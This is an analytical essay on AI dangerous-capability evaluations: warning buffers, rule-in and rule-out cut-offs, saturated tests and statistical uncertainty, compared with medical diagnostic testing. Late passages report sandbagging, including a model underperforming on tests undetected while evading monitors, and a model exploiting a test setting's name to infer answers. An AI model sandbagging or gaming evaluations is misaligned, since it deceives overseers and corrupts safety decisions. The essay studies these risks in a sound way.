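Engineers handle the same problem with a guard band. JCGM 106, an international guide to pass-or-fail decisions based on measurements, uses the term for the gap between the limit a product must meet and the stricter limit the inspector applies. Suppose a bolt may be at most 10.00 mm wide, and the gauge has a standard uncertainty of 0.01 mm. A common rule sets the guard band at twice the uncertainty, so the inspector accepts only bolts that measure 9.98 mm or less. If errors follow a bell curve, a bolt that measures exactly 9.98 mm has about a 2% chance of being too wide. A wider guard band would let fewer bad bolts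 through, but the factory would throw away more good ones.

The same method works for test scores. Anthropic's first policy set one of its thresholds at a 50% success rate on tasks that a model would need to copy itself and survive on its own. Results on METR's 195 tasks had a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction. With that margin, a 50% threshold needs a 6-point guard band, so the warning should go off at 44%. A test with a tenth as many tasks would have a margin about three times as wide and would need a warning level of around 31%.

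By the earlier conversion, 6 points correspond to about 1.7x in effective compute, so measurement error alone could use up the 1.5x that remains in the worst case. The full 6x buffer corresponds to about 20 points, which would put the warning level at 30%.

Running each task only a few times makes the error worse. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of its attempts, a low bar meant to provide part of the buffer. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Testers would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of failing every one below 5%.

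A guard band covers only random error. Poor elicitation consistently makes scores too low, so repeating a test with the same weak prompt gives the same low score. Engineers can also compare a bolt directly with its limit because both are in millimeters. Developers define a capability threshold by what a model could help someone do, so they have to judge which test score corresponds to it.

The buffer would have to cover three allowances multiplied together: 4x for growth between tests, 2x for later gains from tools and prompting, and 1.7x for measurement error. That comes to about 14x, or 14 months of progress at 9x a year. If later gains are 5x instead, the total is 34x. These totals are pessimistic because they assume everything goes wrong at once, which is unlikely, but a 6x buffer looks too small even allowing for that.

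A 14x buffer would make a developer strengthen its safeguards more than a year before it had to, so developers have reason to shrink it. Testing after every doubling of effective compute, which Anthropic's first policy mentioned as a possibility for more dangerous models, would cut the buffer to about 7x. Using more tasks and more attempts reduces measurement error. Better elicitation reduces the allowance for missed abilities, but it cannot account for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

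### Two meanings of "yellow line"

People who work on AI safety often call the capability threshold a red line and the warning before it a yellow line. They use "yellow line" for two things, only one of which guarantees any distance from the red line.

A yellow line can be a level of ability set below the dangerous one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes yellow lines as early warnings that a system is approaching a dangerous level, or red line. A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and one above it would need stricter safety measures. The laboratory has since used both lines in its risk management framework.

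The paper's name comes from a graph with AI capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally, both would improve at the same rate, along a 45-degree line. The red lines lie where capability is far ahead of safety. A model's distance from danger therefore depends on its protections as well as its capabilities, and better protections would let a more capable model stay clear of the red lines. Yang and colleagues leave the placement of the lines to future scientific consensus.

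In the other sense, a yellow line is an easier test. An Anthropic employee explained in 2024 that the company designed its yellow-line tests to be simpler to build or run than the red-line tests, on the condition that any model that fails the easier test would also fail the harder one. The employee's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and survive on its own. The full task includes registering a web address that misspells a real one. The easier version omits that step because the supply of good misspellings is limited and testing uses them up.

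The easier test works like a rule-out cut-off. A model that can do every step can also do all but one, so every model over the red line should pass, giving the test a sensitivity of 100% by design. A model that fails is therefore below the red line. The design doesn't guarantee any particular specificity, so models below the line may pass too, and the developer has to investigate further or act as if a model that passes were dangerous.

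That logic depends on the easier test really being easier. It holds when the testers remove a step. It is weaker when they replace a practical task with a multiple-choice exam, since someone could have the practical skill and still do badly on the exam. It also fails if the model does not use its full ability. Anthropic warned in its first policy that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to help in a test even though it has the ability.

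A rule-out test also loses its value when nearly everyone is above the cut-off. This happens with NT-proBNP in the oldest patients, and it has happened with the easy biology tests, which nearly all leading models now pass. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use them to make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either.

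An easier test doesn't guarantee a developer any particular amount of warning time. If the step that the testers left out is trivial, a model could fail both versions this spring and pass both in the summer. The Anthropic employee described the two protections as stacked, with the easy tests there to rule out passing the red-line tests, and the red-line tests meant to trigger 6x before the real danger. Without that 6x buffer, the easy tests would protect against missing a dangerous model today, but the next model could still be dangerous.

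### Buffers without a number

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets an alert threshold for each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert threshold is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. It can be based on test results, expert judgment or other information, rather than on a fixed multiple or a simplified test.

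This definition rightly ties the size of the buffer to the time until the next assessment. If Google expects models to improve 3x before then, the alert threshold should be at least 3x below the critical level. But the next assessment has no fixed date. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release to outsiders, and assesses later versions if they are so much more capable that the earlier safety argument may no longer hold. An outsider who doesn't know the interval or the expected growth can't work out the buffer's size.

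Google also reserves the right to test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up. It may also update a threshold after a model sets off an alert, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks are acceptable. Google sets out the rest of its response in a plan it draws up at the time.

Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical ones. Google uses them for abilities that already pose a significant risk, and reaching one calls for proportionate protections. They are easy to confuse with alert thresholds, which indicate that a more dangerous capability may be close.

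Google makes less allowance for missed abilities in AI research and development than in other areas. Outsiders might work harder than Google's testers to get help with a weapon, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than it does into using its models for AI research. Its own progress is therefore a reasonable guide to what the models can do in this area. This reasoning holds as long as Google keeps the weights to itself and stays among the leaders in the field.

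The European Union asks for a margin with a wider scope. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, companies that sign agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate", and it must take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model after the assessment
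- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or a bad record of similar assessments in the past
- failures of the safeguards, such as users finding a way around them

The first two kinds largely match the parts of the buffer described above. Those parts don't include failing safeguards, which matter most once a model is over a threshold and the company relies on its protections instead of on the model's limits. Past accuracy is also useful for setting the margin, because a company that has predicted the scores of its last five models can see how often and by how much it guessed too low.

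The code also has a timing rule that works like a warning level. A company must act if the risks are unacceptable now or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. But the code gives no number for "soon" or for the margin. The code is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing for these models on August 2, 2026.

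METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, proposes margins that grow with uncertainty. It also shows how a company could state a buffer without using effective compute. One of its cyberattack thresholds is reached when a model can solve, half of the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If a company set its warning level at two hours, anyone could see that the buffer is two doublings of task length. The company could convert that buffer into months if it knew how long a doubling takes.

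### Fixed or adjustable

Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping the 6x buffer in October 2024. It had found that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and it considered the science of evaluation too immature for confident predictions about the precise buffer a model needs. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate informally how further growth and research would change a model's results. The company said it still aspired to a precise buffer.

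The arithmetic supports Anthropic's decision not to keep the 6x buffer, since reasonable assumptions give anything from about 7x to 34x. Keeping 6x because it had already been published would have meant following a precise rule with little justification.

A fixed buffer does have one technical advantage. If a company states both the buffer and the test interval in effective compute, their ratio stays the same however fast models improve. For example, if the warning threshold is one-sixth of the dangerous level and the company tests at every 4x increase, a margin of at least 1.5x remains whether that increase takes a year or a month, as long as the company runs each test on time. Faster progress does leave less time to run the tests and build safeguards.

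The stronger argument for a fixed number is about incentives. The people who decide whether a model is close to a threshold work for the company that wants to release it. If the rule is fixed and published, they have to break it or openly change it to go ahead. If the warning level is adjustable, they can decide that the old one was too cautious, perhaps correctly, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was justified or just convenient. Lowering the warning level doesn't raise this problem, so a sensible compromise would let a company lower it at any time but raise it only after publishing the evidence.

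Coste and Pouchot's method for medical tests suggests how a company could set its buffer by a fixed rule instead of a fixed number. Their cut-offs move when the prior probability changes, but the doctor's targets and the formula stay the same. An AI company could likewise publish its test interval, its estimate of growth and its allowances for later gains and measurement error, and calculate the buffer from them. If growth rose from 9x to 81x a year, anyone could see that six months between tests now allowed for 9x growth instead of 3x, and that the company had to test more often or warn earlier. The allowance for later gains would remain the weak point. The most relevant estimates run from about 2x to 8x, so two honest companies with the same models could publish buffers that differ by a factor of four.

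## Reading a borderline capability result

Once a company has chosen a warning level, it has to decide which side of that level a model is on, and test scores often don't settle this. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that two models had scored above a threshold of 20% of trials. One of them had succeeded in 8 of 29 trials, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would do at least that well about one time in five. More trials would reduce the uncertainty about a model's true success rate, but they would not show how often a dangerous model scores below the threshold, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous.

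### How Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides tests into two kinds. Rule-out evaluations are meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold. If the model scores below a set mark, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the ability. Rule-in evaluations are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so they require reliable success on harder tasks and typically involve trials with people. They are much harder to run than rule-out evaluations, which make up most of Anthropic's tests.

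The main question was whether either model reached the threshold for ASL-3 protections, which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain biological or similar weapons. Three of the tests had two cut-offs.

| Test | Rule-out cut-off | Rule-in cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long biology tasks, set 1 | 50% | 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long biology tasks, set 2 | 50% | 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
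| Trial with people | 2.8x | 5x | 2.53x | 1.70x |

In the trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days on a planning task, either with a model or with only the internet. Average scores were 25% without a model, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The table shows each model's "uplift", the ratio of its group's score to the score without a model. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8x to be acceptable and an uplift of 5x or more to be a significant extra risk.

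By the table's cutoffs, Opus 4 is ruled in on one set of biology tasks, indeterminate on the other, and ruled out in the trial. But Anthropic decided that the trial's 2.53x was too close to 2.8x to rule the ability out, and it released Opus 4 under the stronger protections as a precaution.

The trial's small size supports that decision. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 percentage points for both the Opus 4 group and the group without a model. If these margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true uplift could be from about 1.8x to 3.6x. If they are 95% margins, it could be from 1.4x to 4.4x, and both ranges include 2.8x.

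However, the trial could not have ruled the ability in. People without a model scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4x. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a raw gain of 0.8, could not have been met either, because the largest possible gain was 0.75.

The case for clearing Sonnet 4 was weaker than the table suggests. Anthropic noted that the model scored below the rule-in cut-off on the long biology tasks. But a model has to score below the rule-out cut-off to be cleared, and Sonnet 4 scored above it on both sets of tasks. Anthropic's own rule for such scores was to evaluate further. The trial and three days of questioning by outside experts both suggested low risk, but the trial participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. The uplift for that version could have been as high as 2.5x or 3.0x, depending on what the margins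 mean. Anthropic may well have been right about Sonnet 4, but it reached that conclusion by weighing all the evidence and could not have reached it from the cut-offs alone.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and weak evidence

Six shorter computational biology tasks concerned a higher threshold, ASL-4, which covers substantial help to state weapons programs. Outside partners helped Anthropic set lower and upper bounds for each task. Every model scored clearly below what Anthropic calls the "rule-out bar" on four tasks. On the fifth, half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were above the lower bound, and on the sixth, a substantial number were.

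Anthropic found that models could get very high scores on some of these tasks by remembering or looking up published answers, although the tasks were meant to measure work on new problems. It concluded that both models were still far from the threshold. Leaked answers are a good reason to distrust a high score, but not to treat it as a low one. If leaks explain the high scores on those two tasks, the results are closer to invalid than to negative, as Shinkins and colleagues use those words, which would leave Anthropic with four negative results instead of six.

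Another biology test had no clear threshold for concern. Its designers expected human experts to score about 10%, which models had already passed. Anthropic therefore used the test only as weak evidence, reasoning that Opus 4 had probably not made a big advance if it did about as well as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41.

Two similar scores on a noisy test are weak evidence. If Anthropic's margins of 0.08 and 0.10 are 95% margins, the true difference could be anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 17. Comparing each model with the one before it can also hide gradual change, which Anthropic calls a "frog-boiling effect". Four successive rises of 4 points would each look like no change but would add up to 16 points. For this reason, Anthropic did not count the test as a strong rule-out.

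### Fifteen successes in 46 trials

Anthropic set a single cut-off for one test of software skill, in which a model had to write a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. A trial succeeded if the program was accurate enough. If fewer than 20% of trials succeeded, Anthropic would conclude that the model could not yet do a wide range of software jobs that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials (33%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%). Anthropic reported both as above the cut-off.

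A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with a result. Wilson's formula, a common way to calculate it, gives an interval of about 21% to 47% for Opus 4, with the lower end just above the 20% line. The interval for Sonnet 4 is about 15% to 46%, which includes the line. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would do at least as well as Opus 4 about 3% of the time, and at least as well as Sonnet 4 about 21% of the time. Even the Opus 4 result is borderline, because a more cautious formula, the exact method, puts the lower end of its interval at about 19.5%.

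The same formula turns a single threshold into two cut-offs, and the indeterminate zone between them depends on the number of trials. The table shows how many successes would put the entire Wilson interval above or below 20%.

| Trials | Clearly below 20% | Indeterminate | Clearly above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0–1 | 2–10 | 11 or more |
| 46 | 0–3 | 4–14 | 15 or more |
| 200 | 0–28 | 29–51 | 52 or more |

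This zone comes entirely from noise, so running more trials shrinks it. If Sonnet 4 had kept succeeding at the same rate, about 110 trials would have been enough to put it clearly above the threshold.

Calling Sonnet 4 "above" the threshold was harmless here because the test was only meant to rule the ability out, so a model that might be above the threshold is treated the same as one that certainly is. Calling an uncertain result "below" would matter much more. With 29 trials, a developer could record 5 successes (17%) as "below threshold" even though the true rate could easily be 30%.

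A small test can give a clear answer when the score is far from the threshold. Anthropic used 33 knowledge questions and required the model to do at least as well as experts on 27 of them, or 82%. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, with an uncertainty interval of about 35% to 68%, well below the threshold. Anthropic still considered the score unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand, and the interval doesn't account for grading errors.

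It also leaves out how well the tasks represent the ability being tested. All 46 trials were attempts at the same task, so a thousand more would not show how Opus 4 does on other software jobs. Anthropic had a broader test, with 42 real programming problems, a threshold of 50% and ten runs. Opus 4 solved 16.6 problems on average (40%), which Anthropic reported as below threshold. Ten runs average out most of the luck within each problem, but there are still only 42 problems. If they are a random sample of such work, the interval could be as wide as 26% to 55%, which again includes the threshold.

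### Few tasks and many attempts

The most expensive tests often have only a handful of tasks, so chance can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model meets the threshold if it passes at least half the tasks in a test. A model that would pass 60% of all such tasks is above the threshold, but on a five-task test it will pass two or fewer, and so fall short, about 32% of the time. The chance of falling short drops to 13% with 20 tasks and 6% with 50.

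Errors in the other direction are just as common. A model that would pass only 40% of such tasks has a 32% chance of reaching the bar on a five-task test. The test distinguishes those two models with a sensitivity and specificity of 68%, and reaching the bar has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

A developer can raise sensitivity without writing more tasks by letting the model attempt each task several times. Anthropic's early rule that one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task has this effect. The next table shows how often different models would reach the bar of three tasks out of five under this rule, if all the tasks are equally hard.

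| Success rate per try | Reaches the bar with one try per task | Reaches the bar with ten tries per task |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 77% |
| 20% | 6% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% | Almost 100% |

One try per task would miss the model with a 60% success rate a third of the time, but allowing several tries means it almost never falls short. This also lowers specificity, since a model that fails 19 times out of 20 now reaches the threshold about a third of the time. For a rule-out test, the added sensitivity is usually worth the lost specificity. A developer who wants to confirm that a model has an ability should not use the same rule.

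Anthropic's cut-offs of 50% and 80% for the second set of long biology tasks applied to the chance of at least one success in five attempts. If the tasks were equally hard, those cut-offs would correspond to success rates of about 13% and 28% per attempt, and Opus 4's score of 72% would correspond to about 22%.

Counting a model's best attempt makes sense if the user can recognize a good answer, because one success is then enough, but a user who can't may pick a bad one. On the biology test without a threshold, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 when graders took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average because it thought a malicious user could not tell which answers were right. That seems reasonable for a novice, but an expert might get closer to 0.81.

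How a developer combines tests has similar effects. One set of four biology tests counted as passed only if a model matched human experts on all four. Opus 4 matched them on three but fell well short on the other, which tested reading figures, so it did not reach the threshold. Requiring success on every test lowers sensitivity, which is a strange choice for a test meant to rule an ability out. A model could be dangerous in several ways without being good at reading figures. Anthropic was more cautious elsewhere. It trained and tested several versions of each model and used the best score from any version in its final assessment.

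### When every model passes

A rule-out test is saturated when nearly every new model scores above its cut-off, much as nearly all very old patients do on NT-proBNP. A score above the cut-off then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because harmless models are about as likely to get one as dangerous models are.

Anthropic declared the duplicate-removal test saturated as soon as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 passed it, and stopped using it to rule anything out. A multiple-choice virology test had also become saturated earlier. Its threshold was 22.1%, the average score of human experts, and Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded that. By September 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, not counting questions the model refused to answer.

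The same problem soon arose at higher thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model "roughly reached" the scores Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out the ability to automate a junior AI researcher's work. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold, based partly on a staff survey. In biology, it found the case for ruling out the ASL-4 threshold less clear than it would have liked and warned that a clear rule-out might soon be difficult or impossible.

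Scores kept rising in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Companies have responded to saturation in several ways, each of which has a drawback.

Anthropic sometimes compares a new model with one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) argues in part that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions). This comparison still works when both models pass every test, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. It also can't help with a model that is stronger than all its predecessors.

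The company can acknowledge that it is less certain about such a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of "increased uncertainty". A doctor makes a similar adjustment when less sure that a patient is healthy, even if no test has come back positive.

OpenAI has mostly replaced old tests with harder ones. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it had retired two cybersecurity tests for its High threshold because models had saturated them. It was also considering retiring a 156-question biology test on which Astra scored 48% against a threshold of 36.4%. Astra already scores 100% on one of the replacement cybersecurity tests, even at the lowest reasoning effort, though OpenAI thinks Astra's knowledge of old, published security flaws may have inflated the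 score. The company built another version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

Saturated tests for the High threshold matter little in biology, because OpenAI already treats its leading models as High there and applies the safeguards. It is still unclear whether those models have reached Critical, and the tests for Critical leave plenty of room for higher scores. On one, with a threshold of 0.600, Astra scored 0.528, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, and a simple baseline scored 0.288. Astra scored 0.40 on a second test with a threshold of 0.60, and 0.45 on a third with a threshold of 0.75.

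Those thresholds are much less certain than the scores. OpenAI calls them "indicative" and says setting them is difficult. It chose 0.60 and 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. In medicine, this would be like asking 14 cardiologists to set a BNP cut-off before anyone had measured BNP in patients with heart failure. Their cut-off would be better than none, but a result just below it would give a patient little reassurance.

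OpenAI's November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, show how hard flat scores are to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's assessment that both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating in AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz notes that scores fell slightly on the High-level biology tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) likewise describes mixed changes and no "distinct step change" in biological abilities.

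The simplest explanation is that the new model is about as good at biology as the last one. But Mowshowitz also worries about sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In September, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This makes a score below a Critical threshold weaker evidence than it would be for a model that always tried its best, though it does not show that either model sandbagged the biology tests.

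OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates tests that assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments", much as Anthropic labeled some results as weak evidence. The newest tests are often small. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes an exploratory test in which a model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If testers scored each prediction as right or wrong, 15 correct out of 21 would have an interval of about 50% to 86%, so the model might be doing no better than chance. OpenAI seems right to call this test exploratory.

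Another way to deal with saturation is to move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, as Google is free to do. This restores a working warning, provided that Google has evidence besides the test that has just stopped being useful.

### No models of known status

Harder tests and more trials would reduce noise and saturation, but AI developers would still have nothing equivalent to a final diagnosis. The ICON researchers had one for every patient in their heart failure study. Although some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, the researchers could use them to measure how often each cut-off misclassified patients.

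Most dangerous AI abilities have no comparable reference standard, and there is no population of models whose true status is known. When Anthropic set a rule-out cut-off at 50%, it could not check what share of dangerous models score above 50%. The cut-off's sensitivity is therefore unknown, as is its specificity. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it has a limited understanding of how a model's abilities translate into real-world biological risk, partly because it can't access some of the relevant information.

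Testers could not get nearly enough dangerous models to measure a cut-off's sensitivity reliably. Showing with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 95% would require 59 such models in a row to score above the cut-off. Even if a company had trained that many, they would not be 59 independent cases, because successive models share data and methods. People also use different tools and prompts with each new generation, so a sensitivity measured on old models might not hold for new ones.

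Developers rely on the argument that any model with the dangerous ability would also pass an easier test. This is hard to defend when passing means scoring 50% on a set of related tasks, because a dangerous model could score lower.

Sometimes there is no good standard for judging the answers to individual questions. OpenAI retired a DNA design test partly because its answer key came from another AI model's predictions, which had not been confirmed by laboratory experiments. A model could score well by repeating the other model's mistakes. Medical researchers face the same problem when a reference standard is imperfect, because a new test that shares the standard's errors looks more accurate than it is. OpenAI retired another test after finding that some versions of the model had worked out a hidden fact about the answers from the name of a setting in the test software.

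### Partial standards

The best reply to this objection is that developers have some reference points, such as human performance, and that these could improve. A model that beats specialists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge has knowledge that few people have, whatever the right threshold is. But comparisons with people show how hard a test is, not how dangerous a model that passes it would be, and the comparison groups are small. For its 156-question biology test, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. If those 12 were a random sample of such experts, there would be a 7% chance that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile.

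Trials with people address the real question more directly because they measure how much a model helps someone. They could serve as a reference standard for cheaper tests. If models that score above 50% on the long biology tasks regularly produced a large uplift in trials, that would support the 50% cut-off. There are too few trials for this so far, and Anthropic considers trials based on written plans a much weaker test than carrying out the plan, which also requires materials, practical skill and persistence. All the participants in its 2025 trial made critical errors, including those who used Opus 4.

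Cybersecurity has a better standard than biology, because testers can let a model attack real software in isolation and see whether it succeeds. When Astra found unknown flaws and built working exploits, it demonstrated part of the ability OpenAI was testing for. Outside tests can provide similar evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, included as a control, failed every time.

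These results agree with OpenAI's classification, which put Sol at High and both Astra models at Critical. The agreement is reassuring, but it rests on only three models and has the same weakness as medical studies that compare only clearly ill people with clearly healthy ones. Also, although a working exploit proves that the model can build one, a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

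Testers can also check their cut-offs against what happens after release. If a model they had cleared later turns out to be dangerous, they can look up its old scores and see which rule-out cut-offs were too high. They can rarely learn that a cut-off was too low, because a model that never causes harm provides much less evidence, especially if its developer released it under strong safeguards. If nobody ever uses Opus 4 to make a weapon, the reason could be that the model was below the threshold or that the protections worked.

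## Choosing the next test

After an inconclusive result, a tester can repeat the same test, wait and measure again, or switch to a different test, which usually costs more. Which one helps depends on why the result was inconclusive. In a Brazilian tuberculosis study, repeating the test settled none of the three borderline samples. Doctors who suspect a heart attack learn more by measuring again after an hour, because a heart attack changes the result faster than most other causes do. AI developers often need a different kind of test. By February 2026, Anthropic had so few useful tests left for one dangerous ability that it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

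### What each option can settle

Repeating a test reduces noise. If the errors are random, the average of four measurements has half the error of a single one. Repetition does not reduce the overlap in true values between people with and without the disease.

Waiting and then retesting works when the condition will develop. It also avoids some of the overlap between the results of people with and without the condition, because the tester can compare patients with their own earlier results instead of with other people. Waiting is unsuitable when delay would be dangerous, as it would be for a patient in shock.

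The main remedy for overlap is to switch to a test that measures something else. For example, kidney disease can raise a patient's NT-proBNP, but an ultrasound scan can still show that the heart is pumping normally.

*Performance of a molecular assay to detect Mycobacterium tuberculosis complex DNA* (Verza, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where repeating a test did not resolve inconclusive results that were not caused by noise. The researchers tested sputum from 302 patients in three Brazilian cities for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria. A reading above 0.275 was positive, and readings from 0.250 to 0.275 formed a gray zone. The laboratories retested the three samples that fell in the gray zone, got inconclusive results again, and dropped the samples from the analysis.

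If noise had put the samples in such a narrow band, at least one would probably have fallen outside it on the second test. More likely, they really did give a weak signal, perhaps because of slight contamination. The study's other evidence indicated that none of the three patients had tuberculosis. It included a bacterial culture, which takes about 30 days, compared with two for the DNA test. Dropping the samples slightly raised the DNA test's reported specificity, which would have been 92% instead of 93% if the researchers had counted them as false positives.

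### When two tests make the same mistake

A second test adds most when its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and 16% of them test negative, as do 80% of the rest. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Of the patients who test negative, 48 have the disease and 560 don't, so a patient with a negative result still has a 7.9% chance of disease.

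If everyone with a negative result takes a second test that is equally accurate and makes independent errors, about 8 people with the disease and 448 without it will test negative again. Their chance of disease falls from 7.9% to 1.7%. But if the second test misses the same 48 people with the disease and clears the same 560 without it, it adds no information, and the chance stays at 7.9%. A doctor who rules out the disease below 2% could send a patient home after two negative results only if the tests' errors were independent.

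Most pairs of tests fall between these extremes, as the Brazilian data show. Laboratories usually look for tuberculosis first with a smear, in which a technician searches for bacteria under a microscope. The DNA test found 45 of the 47 tuberculosis patients with a positive smear (96%), but only 10 of the 18 with a negative smear (56%). Both tests need enough bacteria in the sputum, so both can miss patients who cough up very few.

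Of the 226 patients who were negative on both tests, 8 (3.5%) had tuberculosis. If the tests' errors had been independent, the DNA test would have missed only about 3 of the 18 tuberculosis patients missed by the first test, and the chance of tuberculosis after two negatives would have been 1.3%. Multiplying the two tests' likelihood ratios assumes this independence, so it would have understated the risk, though 18 patients are too few to show precisely by how much.

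### Troponin and the observe group

Damaged heart muscle releases the protein troponin into the blood. Old age and kidney disease also raise troponin levels, so a single moderately high level is hard to interpret. The European Society of Cardiology's pathway for suspected heart attacks therefore includes a second measurement an hour later. The pathway is for patients whose electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) does not already show that they need emergency treatment.

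*Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone* (Yildirim, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-offs for Roche's troponin T test in nanograms per liter.

| Group | Troponin level |
|---|---|
| Ruled out | Below 5 on arrival, if symptoms began more than 3 hours ago, or below 12 with a change of less than 3 in the first hour |
| Observe | Any other combination |
| Ruled in | 52 or more on arrival, or a change of 5 or more in the first hour |

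A patient whose level goes from 16 to 17 is in the observe group. One whose level goes from 16 to 22 is ruled in, although 22 is far below 52, because the rise suggests new damage. Random error is unlikely to explain the rise. It is about 10% at a level of 13, so a patient with a steady level of 13 has less than a 1% chance of showing a change of 5 or more.

Yildirim and colleagues could classify 4,413 patients in Heidelberg, of whom 961 (22%) were in the observe group. The share varies a lot between hospitals. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* (Chapman and Mills, 2020) discusses a pooled analysis in which it ranged from 22% to 37%, and *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction* reports 40% of 407 patients.

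Only 7.2% of the Heidelberg observe group had had a heart attack, but half were 74 or older, about half had coronary artery disease, and 5.1% died within a year. In the pooled analysis, 8.1% of observe patients died or had a major cardiac event within a year, compared with 10% of those ruled in. As with natriuretic peptides, ruling out the suspected disease doesn't explain why the level is raised.

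Patients in the observe group have a third troponin measurement three hours after arrival, often with an ultrasound scan of the heart. Repeating the troponin test is cheap, and a few more hours could reveal a change. If the diagnosis is still unclear, doctors switch to tests that examine the heart or its arteries directly. Patients who still seem likely to have a blocked artery usually have an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries through a catheter. For those who seem less likely to have one, doctors can use a CT scan or a stress test.

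There is good evidence that planning tests this way saves time. Chapman and Mills describe a randomized trial of 3,378 patients in which emergency departments sent home 45% under the one-hour pathway and 32% under standard care. The median stay was an hour shorter under the pathway, which was no less safe.

Yildirim and colleagues tried to sort the observe group further with the GRACE score, which combines age, heart rate, blood pressure, kidney function and other measurements. In Heidelberg, 5 of the 362 patients with a low score (1.4%) died within a year, compared with 44 of the other 599 (7.3%). The score separated patients much less sharply in a second group, in Hamburg, where 7 of the 171 low-score patients died (4.1%), compared with 38 of the other 418 (9.1%). The researchers say the Hamburg group confirmed their findings, but a doctor there would have less reason to send a low-score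 patient home.

### Repeating and waiting with AI models

Repeated trials of an AI model reduce noise, but they can't correct for a poor testing setup. For example, in one test reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Its best result with Anthropic's standard tools was a 190-fold speedup, just short of the 200-fold that Anthropic equates with about eight hours of expert work. With an experimental set of tools, it reached 427-fold, well above the 300-fold that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. Anthropic ran its tests 30 times each, and another 30 runs with the standard tools would probably not have revealed that the model could reach 427-fold.

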